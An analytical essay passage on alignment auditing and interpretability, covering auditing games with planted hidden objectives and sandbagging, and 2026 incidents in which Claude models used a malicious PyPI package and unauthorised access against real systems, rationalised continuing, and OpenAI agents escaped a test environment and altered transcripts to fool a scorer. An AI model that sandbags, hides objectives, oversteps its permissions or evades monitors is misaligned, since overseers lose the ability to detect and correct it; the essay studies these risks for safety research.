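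Outside such narrow tasks, many of the largest connections are meaningless. Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how often both features are active at once. In 2026, Anthropic used these weighted connections to compare similar-looking features related to desperation. Only one led to features for acting on desperation, and boosting it made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test where it normally refuses.

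The weighting seriously weakens claims that a mechanism is absent. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so the weighting reduces their connection to zero. A map built this way could therefore omit a feature that permanently suppresses a model's refusals.

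## Testing whether something is absent

A method that sometimes misses things can still provide evidence when it finds nothing. If a scan detects most tumours, a clear result makes a tumour less likely but doesn't rule one out. Similarly, the strength of the evidence from a clean audit of a language model depends on how often the audit would have found the problem if it were there.

### What a clean result is worth

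Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden objective. An audit would find such an objective 60 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm for 5 per cent of models that have none. Of 1,000 models like this one, 100 have a hidden objective, and the audit misses 40 of them. It clears 855 of the other 900. So 895 models get a clean result, and 40 of those, or about 4.5 per cent, have a hidden objective.

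If $p$ is the starting probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{objective} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)} .$$

With a detection rate of 30 per cent, the audit misses 70 of the 100. The chance after a clean result is then 70 in 925, or about 7.6 per cent, so the developer has learned very little. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a detection rate of about 91 per cent, and reducing it to 0.1 per cent would require about 99.1 per cent.

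False alarms hardly affect the value of a clean result. If the audit detects 60 per cent of hidden objectives, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent only raises the chance that a model with a clean result has a hidden objective from 4.5 to 5.3 per cent. False alarms matter much more when the audit reports a problem, because the same increase lowers the chance that the report is right from 57 to 25 per cent.

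The starting figure of 10 per cent is a judgement. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should still put the chance at about 30 per cent after the same clean result. So two people who agree about the quality of an audit can still disagree about whether to release the model.

Researchers can measure a detection rate only on models whose objectives are known, so they give a model an objective, secret or quirk and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. They call this an auditing game.

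### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden motive to exploit biases in reward models, and four teams tried to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Researchers later used the same hidden motive to test natural language autoencoders.

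Nanda recalled in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one team with a sparse autoencoder won remarkably fast. Its member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the value of looking inside the model, because the losing team lacked the training data as well as the weights. With only four teams and one model, it also provides little evidence about the general detection rate. People can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

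AI agents can replay the game as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent, partly because single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. Anthropic developed the agent on the same game that it used to test it, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

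### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger test from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on chats that demonstrated it and others on fictional documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed them good refusals or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, planting method and concealment method.

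The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time when it could only chat with the audited model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without any access to the model's internals. With this tool, a second model wrote many openings of ordinary text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format.

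Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and only on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for behaviours planted with documents and hidden by the milder method, but only from 33.5 to 34.4 per cent for behaviours planted with chats and hidden in the same way. On models that had received the stricter training, agents with these tools had success rates 3 to 4 points lower than agents without them.

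We can see what such rates would mean for a clean result by putting them into the formula with the same 10 per cent starting chance and 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Audit in *AuditBench* | Detection rate | Chance of a hidden behaviour after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 7.0% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.7% |
| Best tool, planted with documents, milder hiding | 86.6% | 1.5% |
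| Average tool, planted with chats, stricter hiding | 22.2% | 8.3% |

The last column is only a rough guide. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent has this information, so it never has to determine whether a model has one, and nobody measured a false-alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses also makes the task easier than a real audit, where the auditor would still have to work out which of ten suspicions was right.

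Some of the failures were the agent's fault. In a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A stronger agent might have made the connection. In other cases, the internal tools helped. For one version of a model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. With two of the tools that needed no internal access, it found the bias in 15.

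A search of the activations can also fail because the model isn't using the hidden information. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret word, follow an encoded instruction, or act on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that they know it. When an auditor asked for the secret directly, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders generally helped, but it worked better to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the instruction and for the user's gender, although guessing the gender would have worked half the time. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving its secret, so the activations often don't contain it.

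### Tests that include innocent models

Measuring false alarms requires models without the behavior being tested for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, included three such models. Two other models deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The team that built the models also gave them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

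The auditors spent 160 person-hours using transcripts, prompts and probes, but missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model, but the distracting habits also triggered them. When the auditors were then allowed to train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, but a developer would have no reason to act on warnings from an audit that flags every innocent model.

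An easier test went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it from auditors. They also included two versions that were not trained to sabotage. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly.

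The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had also recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of transcripts, many showing milder misbehaviour. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Even so, the auditor judged only that the innocent models were less than 50 per cent likely to be saboteurs, which is far from clearing them.

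Three successes out of three also leave a lot of room for doubt. An audit that detects only 37 per cent of overt saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in twenty. At that detection rate, a clean result would lower a 10 per cent suspicion of sabotage only to about 6.9 per cent.

### Planted behaviours and natural ones

These detection rates are useful for a real audit only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training. There are good reasons to think that many are easier. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of random web text, and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

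$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}_{j,n} - h^{\text{original}}_{j,n}\big).$$

The text had nothing to do with the new training, yet when the researchers decoded the difference for a model that had learned false facts about baking, they got words such as "culinary". An agent with access to this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The abstract of *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* similarly reports that the changes from such training are concentrated in a few directions in the weights.

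A quirk that emerged from training on widely varied text would probably not leave such obvious traces. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the narrow training mostly removed them. In an early draft of their own work, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed in unrelated chats, and the methods that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. After they added ten unrelated examples for every relevant one, nearly every method did poorly on direct requests for that word.

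Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform without reasoning about it, so the models' written reasoning contained no plan. A model that sandbagged without being deliberately trained to might have to reason about when and how to do it. But it might also adapt to the auditors' methods, which a model with a fixed password cannot do.

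The error could therefore go in either direction, and it could be large. Within *AuditBench*, the best tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours planted with documents and hidden by the milder method, but only about 31 per cent of those planted with chats. The 14 behaviours and the base model were the same in both cases, so a single rate from one benchmark is a poor guide to a new model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted behaviour, since nobody knows which kind is most realistic. But in 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant certain behaviours that no feasible test will detect.

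### Nanda's argument

Many people hope that interpretability will succeed where behavioural tests fail. A deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear, but faking its internal calculations would presumably be harder. Amodei suggested that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically, instead of discovering them one at a time.

Nanda used to share this hope, but his *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (May 2025) argued that it rests on a double standard. People who hold it take the flaws of behavioural tests seriously but assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. Superposition and the errors in current tools would rule out very confident conclusions even if models never tried to hide anything. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is "really" thinking to check their readings against.

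He argues that researchers can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis about a model, but that to rule out deception they would have to know they hadn't missed it. He asks whether understanding 90 per cent of a model would be enough, or 99, or 99.99. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He has the same doubt about behavioural tests, and doesn't expect them or interpretability to provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people.

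The auditing games support Nanda on this. He suggests loosely defining high reliability as a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an audit detects at least 99.9 per cent of hidden objectives, researchers would need it to find about 3,000 different ones without a miss, and those would need to be typical of the objectives real models might have. *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours, and its best tool misses two fifths of the time.

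The argument is partly a forecast, and Nanda says he is not that confident in it. A new way of building or studying models could change its conclusion, as could large numbers of AI systems doing interpretability research. The second possibility looks closer now than it did in 2025.

### Replies to Nanda

One commenter on the post replied that researchers could remove deception without finding it. If they understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. This is a clever idea because it would turn proving absence into an engineering task. But the explanations would have to be good enough to replace the model, and neither sparse autoencoders nor the replacement models behind attribution graphs are close to that. Another commenter objected that a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction could also preserve hidden information,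 for instance in the exact values of its features.

A safe model and a dangerous one could give the same answers in every test, and only evidence from inside the models could then distinguish them. That is a good reason to keep looking inside, but it doesn't show that the available methods would detect the difference.

Benchmarks in which behavioural tricks beat internal tools may also be misleading. Companies put far more effort into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into making a test model secretive. Prefilling and similar tricks might therefore work less well on a released model, while its activations might still be informative. Nobody has tested this properly, but *AuditBench* does not show that internal access adds little to audits of real models.

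A more optimistic commenter pointed to probes that had detected strategic deception with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on unfamiliar kinds of input and new generations of models. Many probes perform poorly on new datasets, which supports his view.

### Combining imperfect methods

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect any method to guarantee that a neural network isn't deceptive, and compared such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you. He still recommends interpretability, as one of many imperfect methods used together in the hope that one will catch what another misses. His team later moved from trying to understand models completely to work it could test on concrete tasks, as he explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

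Combining methods gives stronger evidence of absence if they fail independently. Suppose a developer uses two methods, each with a detection rate of 60 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Both would miss a hidden objective 16 per cent of the time, so two clean results would lower the chance that the model has one from 10 per cent to about 1.9 per cent. A third independent method with the same rates would lower it to about 0.8 per cent if its result were also clean. False alarms would also increase, with at least one of the three methods flagging about 14 per cent of models without a hidden objective.

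A second method adds nothing if it always fails when the first does, and it helps less if the two tend to miss the same things. Two methods that both miss 30 per cent of hidden objectives would only lower the chance to about 3.6 per cent.

In *AuditBench*, agents that could read transcripts from an automated tester called Petri recognised the habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted. But they recognised excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agents. A developer who used both approaches would have a good chance of finding either behaviour.

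The model that gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise shows how different tools can share a blind spot. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this behaviour. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles work very differently, but all three read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts involves an Anthropic researcher, the behaviour may never become active, and finding nothing with all three methods is little better evidence of its absence than finding nothing with one. Changing the prompts would probably add more independent evidence than reading the same activations with a fourth method.

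### Claims of absence that evidence can support

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by making a narrower claim, such as that a named component has no effect on a stated set of inputs. Suppose a researcher removes one attention head, runs the model on 10,000 listed prompts with and without it, and finds that no next-token probability changes by more than 0.001. The claim is then true for those prompts and that way of removing the head. The researcher doesn't need to estimate a detection rate, because the test covers every input in the claim.

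If removing an attention head doesn't change the model's output on any of 10,000 prompts, and those prompts are a random sample of the model's ordinary traffic, the researcher can be 95 per cent confident that removing it would change the output on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. This estimate doesn't cover prompts designed to make the head matter. The head may also have contributed to the original outputs, since other heads may have compensated for its removal.

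Some claims hold for every possible input because they follow from the model's design. In a decoder-only transformer, no token can affect the activations at an earlier position. An attention head that reaches back only 4,096 tokens cannot copy anything directly from further away. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the rest of the model. But these claims seldom concern what people worry about, such as goals and deception.

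The best available claims that something is absent specify the kind of problem the audit could have found. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. They do not extend this conclusion to models that hide their sabotage or recognise when they are being tested. If we accept their evidence, an audit that finds nothing is a reason to doubt that a model is an overt saboteur, but much weaker evidence against sabotage by a more careful model.

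Training can similarly support the claim that a model is not hiding an ability. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model they tested. If the same training leaves another model's score unchanged, that is some evidence that the model was not holding back on that test. The evidence is stronger for password-locked models like theirs than for a model that underperforms for its own reasons, because that behavior may be harder to train away.

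## What audits of released models have used internal evidence for

Unlike in an auditing game, nobody knows what the model is hiding when a company audits it before release, so auditors have to check any reading of the activations against other evidence. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which audited its own models.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. It misbehaved in none of them, but it said it suspected a test in more than 80 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025).

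Anthropic could investigate further because it had access to the model's activations. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, an article in a publication about AI, describes features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" that had grown stronger during training. They became active when the model read emails intended to lure it into blackmail. Anthropic then steered the model away from directions like these, in effect replacing each activation $x$ with

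$$x' = x - \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a direction associated with tests and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Some of the directions were very simple. One came from the difference between the model's activations on a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and on the same sentence introducing a real one.

Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, gives the results from Anthropic's system card for the model.

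| Condition | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0 of 100 scenarios |
| Steered away from test-related directions, most settings | 0–5% |
| Steered away from test-related directions, largest effect | 8–9% |
| Steered along random directions | no increase |
| The previous model | about 11% |

Steering Sonnet 4.5 away from the test-related directions also made it mention tests less often. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so general damage from strong steering is unlikely to explain the drop.

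They don't rule out more specific side effects. A direction for fake or suspicious content may also help the model detect manipulative emails, and one for AI safety may help it retrieve information about how an AI should behave. Suppressing either could make the model behave worse even if its representation of whether it was being tested had no influence. The 8 to 9 per cent figure is also the highest from several settings, so it probably overstates the typical effect.

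For these scenarios and directions, the experiment supports the second of the four strengths of claim, that the model uses the information, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. Anthropic thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming. This is plausible, but a model that behaved well only when it suspected someone was watching could produce the same results.

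Later models showed the same pattern. Natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) describes internal representations that appear "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". Sonnet 5 also said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did, though Anthropic had so far found only modest effects on behaviour.

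### Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet

In the summer of 2026, investigators faced the opposite problem, in which models seemed to treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open.

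In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so that the fictional target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's live database.

Throughout, the model generally described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real, and promised to inspect their internal states. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

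The investigators examined Mythos 5's activations with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and the template lens (T-lens), which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word. In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text, even though the model wrote no such words. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19 per cent), the NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real.

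Neither result is strong, because the T-lens difference is small and the NLA figure has no matched control. NLA explanations may also describe only what the model was reading. One mentioned a real page from the payment company Stripe, which Mythos 5 had just loaded. An activation could represent an authentic-looking payment page without representing the conclusion that a payment would affect anyone.

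Other experiments gave clearer evidence that something was wrong with the model's reasoning. The investigators showed each command's output to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real system. They did the same for an unreleased research model involved in another incident.

| Model | Outputs its reasoning treated as real during the incident | Outputs a fresh copy judged real |
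|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Research model, while it was debating the question | 31% | 66% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos 5, because nobody asked it to classify each output during the incident, and it did not address the question 27 per cent of the time. But it described 72 per cent of the outputs as part of a simulation, so missing classifications account for only part of the gap.

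The investigators also edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from chosen points. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of runs without signs of a real network and about 88 per cent of runs with them. It went ahead about 45 per cent of the time in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22 per cent of runs with that statement the model looked for a simulated way to do it instead.

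Anthropic concludes that the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state, and calls the evidence inconclusive on its own. That is about right, because the evidence supports at most the first strength of claim, that the activations contained information about the environment being real. To show that the model used this information, the investigators would have needed an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5, such as strengthening the "real" signal and checking whether the attack stopped.

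The reruns also make the hidden doubt less important as an explanation. If the model often went ahead after writing that the internet might be real, an unwritten doubt would probably not have stopped it either.

### Looking for rationalisation

The unreleased research model had roughly the same abilities as Mythos 5. After its target shut down on schedule, the model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. The model then broke into a neighbouring system belonging to an unrelated party, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

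The investigators interrupted copies of the transcript to ask whether the model would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 responses, the model said it would not. In 210 of those 225, it still continued, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

In 10 of the 210 responses, the NLA explanations repeatedly described the model as rationalising. A response counted only if at least three of five sets of explanations contained such descriptions at ten or more tokens. The investigators found no reliable signal of this kind in responses where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped.

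This control is sensible but may be too small to be convincing. If it consisted of the 15 responses left over from the 225, and rationalisation appeared in them at the same rate of 10 in 210, there would still be a 48 per cent chance of finding none.

The explanations are also ambiguous. Anthropic found similar signals in 4 per cent of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions, and offers a harmless reading of them. The model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and the model was likely to continue, so an explanation such as "building a justification for continuing" might just describe the text. The same reading applies to the research model, so its NLA results show at most that the activations contained something related to justification, not that a wish to finish the task caused the argument.

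The behavioural evidence for bias is better. The research model judged the evidence differently from a fresh copy of itself, and it partly or fully admitted bias in every response to a follow-up question. However, that question had already described its uneven treatment of the evidence, which made agreement easy. Mythos 5 admitted less, and its answers depended on the apparent audience. It acknowledged possible harm 13 per cent of the time normally and 27 per cent when promised a private note.

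### Explanations and monitors without internal evidence

The investigators reached a useful explanation of a third incident without relying on activations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it described the website as real. When the investigators asked, it said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had authorisation.

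They then tested whether authorisation mattered. In reruns of the unedited transcript, Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate, to 67 per cent. A banner forbidding access cut it to 23 per cent, and most of those interactions were harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. These interventions show that evidence about permission affected the model's behaviour far more than evidence about whether the company was real, but they don't show how the model represented permission.

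Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Familiarity is a weak reason to trust a method, especially after the company had to withdraw a conclusion based on what a model wrote. But NLA output includes made-up details, so relying on it instead would not have been safer.

The Mythos 5 incident also shows why developers want monitors that don't depend on the text. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions in the transcript, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

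Anthropic also applied the probe classifiers it uses to guard its public models against misuse for hacking. The probes flagged more than 40 per cent of turns in each of the three main incidents, including many before the model had reached the internet. They evidently detect hacking, but the exercise required hacking, so a monitor for this kind of incident must also detect when the model goes beyond its permission.

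### What developers have said is absent

None of these investigations used internal evidence to declare a model free of a problem. Apart from the signs of rationalisation, Anthropic's internal analysis "did not find evidence" that the research model had hidden its uncertainty or privately represented its environment as real. This doesn't rule out either possibility, because nobody has measured how often the analysis would detect either one.

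Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the broader claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the company's models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce misalignment, an assessment of how the company trained its current models, and the results of its alignment tests. Internal evidence comes in mainly through the alignment tests, so the claim does not depend on interpretability alone.

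The report claims only that the expected harm from severe misalignment confined to particular contexts is low, so such misalignment may still exist. It lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that misalignment of this kind may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The summer's incidents illustrate the second concern. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope, and its pre-release checks gave no warning of behaviour this severe.

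Even establishing that there were no more incidents was difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that included the fourth incident. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Any undiscovered incidents might also be harder to detect than the four known ones.

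### What outside reviewers could check

The research organisation METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. In their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. For an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version and other material. Reviewers who work from a developer's report can judge whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't repeat the measurements or look for activations the developer overlooked.

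METR is due to have more access for its investigation of the Claude incidents. Its agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets it see transcripts from outside the incidents and question staff about confidential matters. Anthropic's description of the agreement doesn't mention access to activations.

Reviewers had no internal evidence to assess in the summer's other major incident, in which AI agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

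Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them, and he reports the same of OpenAI's 51 pages. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either. Henry concludes that the model's internals could have been read but were not. The missing words show only that the reports don't discuss internal evidence, but he is right that a developer that keeps a model's weights can rerun a saved transcript and recover the activations later. Without the weights, investigators have only the transcript.

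Henry also grants that agents who know about an internal monitor may try to evade it. He cites research by Bailey and colleagues in which attackers reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

### Two leading teams change direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they now try to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well and where their expertise gives them an advantage. They measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests that stand in for a larger safety goal. For example, a team that wants to prevent models from hiding their suspicions might measure whether a method can suppress a model's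 awareness that it is being tested.

Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought, and developing something more complicated only if those fail. They allow for curiosity-driven research, but advise researchers to set a time limit and then test what they learned on a proxy task.

They changed strategy partly because most existing techniques struggled with large models that work through long tasks in complex environments, where many of the important behaviours occur. Simple methods had also done surprisingly well. In a talk on the new strategy, Nanda gave the example of the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. He had also become pessimistic about the original goal. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Nanda thinks the most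 ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in December 2026. The team had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and explain how they work together. Lindsey writes that it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is developing ways to monitor misbehaviour that models do not put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

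Much of the urgency comes from recent models. They can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful to monitors. Incidents such as the Mythos 5 attack also create demand for investigations, which often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" or which parts of its context influenced it. And Anthropic wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, because its attempts to train better behaviour often work only in narrow contexts.

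The team still does basic science and plans to study model cognition at several levels of abstraction. One level would be a complete list of neurons and connections. A broader description might be that a model represents its environment as simulated and treats new evidence accordingly. This kind of description would have suited the summer's investigations, which were about beliefs and motives. But a broad description can be plausible without being faithful to the model, and researchers can't check it by confirming that the parts add up to the original model.

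### The case for the ambitious programme

Critics of the pragmatic approach argue that nobody can predict which research will lead to a breakthrough. Newton could not have said in advance what a theory of mechanics would be used for, and requiring results within a few years might have ruled out his work. This is a fair reason not to abandon basic research, but it doesn't show that reverse-engineering neural networks is the basic research most likely to succeed.

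A more specific objection is that if researchers keep only the interpretability methods that beat prompting or a simple probe, they will end up with ones that do well on today's tasks, whether or not those methods help anyone understand a model. NLAs could be an example. They produce useful leads, but it is hard to trace which part of an activation led to a particular phrase, and some phrases are made up. A team that judged NLAs only by how often they helped auditors might never find out why they fail.

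Proxy tasks also provide particularly weak support for claims that something is absent from a model. Researchers can score a method on detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested, or motives planted in it, because they already know to look for them. A high score is little evidence about misbehaviour that nobody has thought of, such as the combination of circumstances that Anthropic's tests missed in Mythos 5. Unlike any collection of successful proxy tasks, a full account of a model's mechanisms could in principle cover such cases.

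It is unclear whether anyone can produce such an account. Since DeepMind announced its change of direction, Goodfire's evidence that many neurons are readable and the attempts to split up a model's weights have made the first steps look somewhat more feasible. Neither line of work has yet explained a large model's behaviour as a whole, and developers have to decide now whether to release models like Mythos 5. It makes sense for their teams to spend most of their effort on methods they can use in those decisions. It also makes sense for some researchers to keep working on the more complete account, because the practical methods have so far produced only "weakly suggestive" evidence in the cases where a clear answer mattered most.
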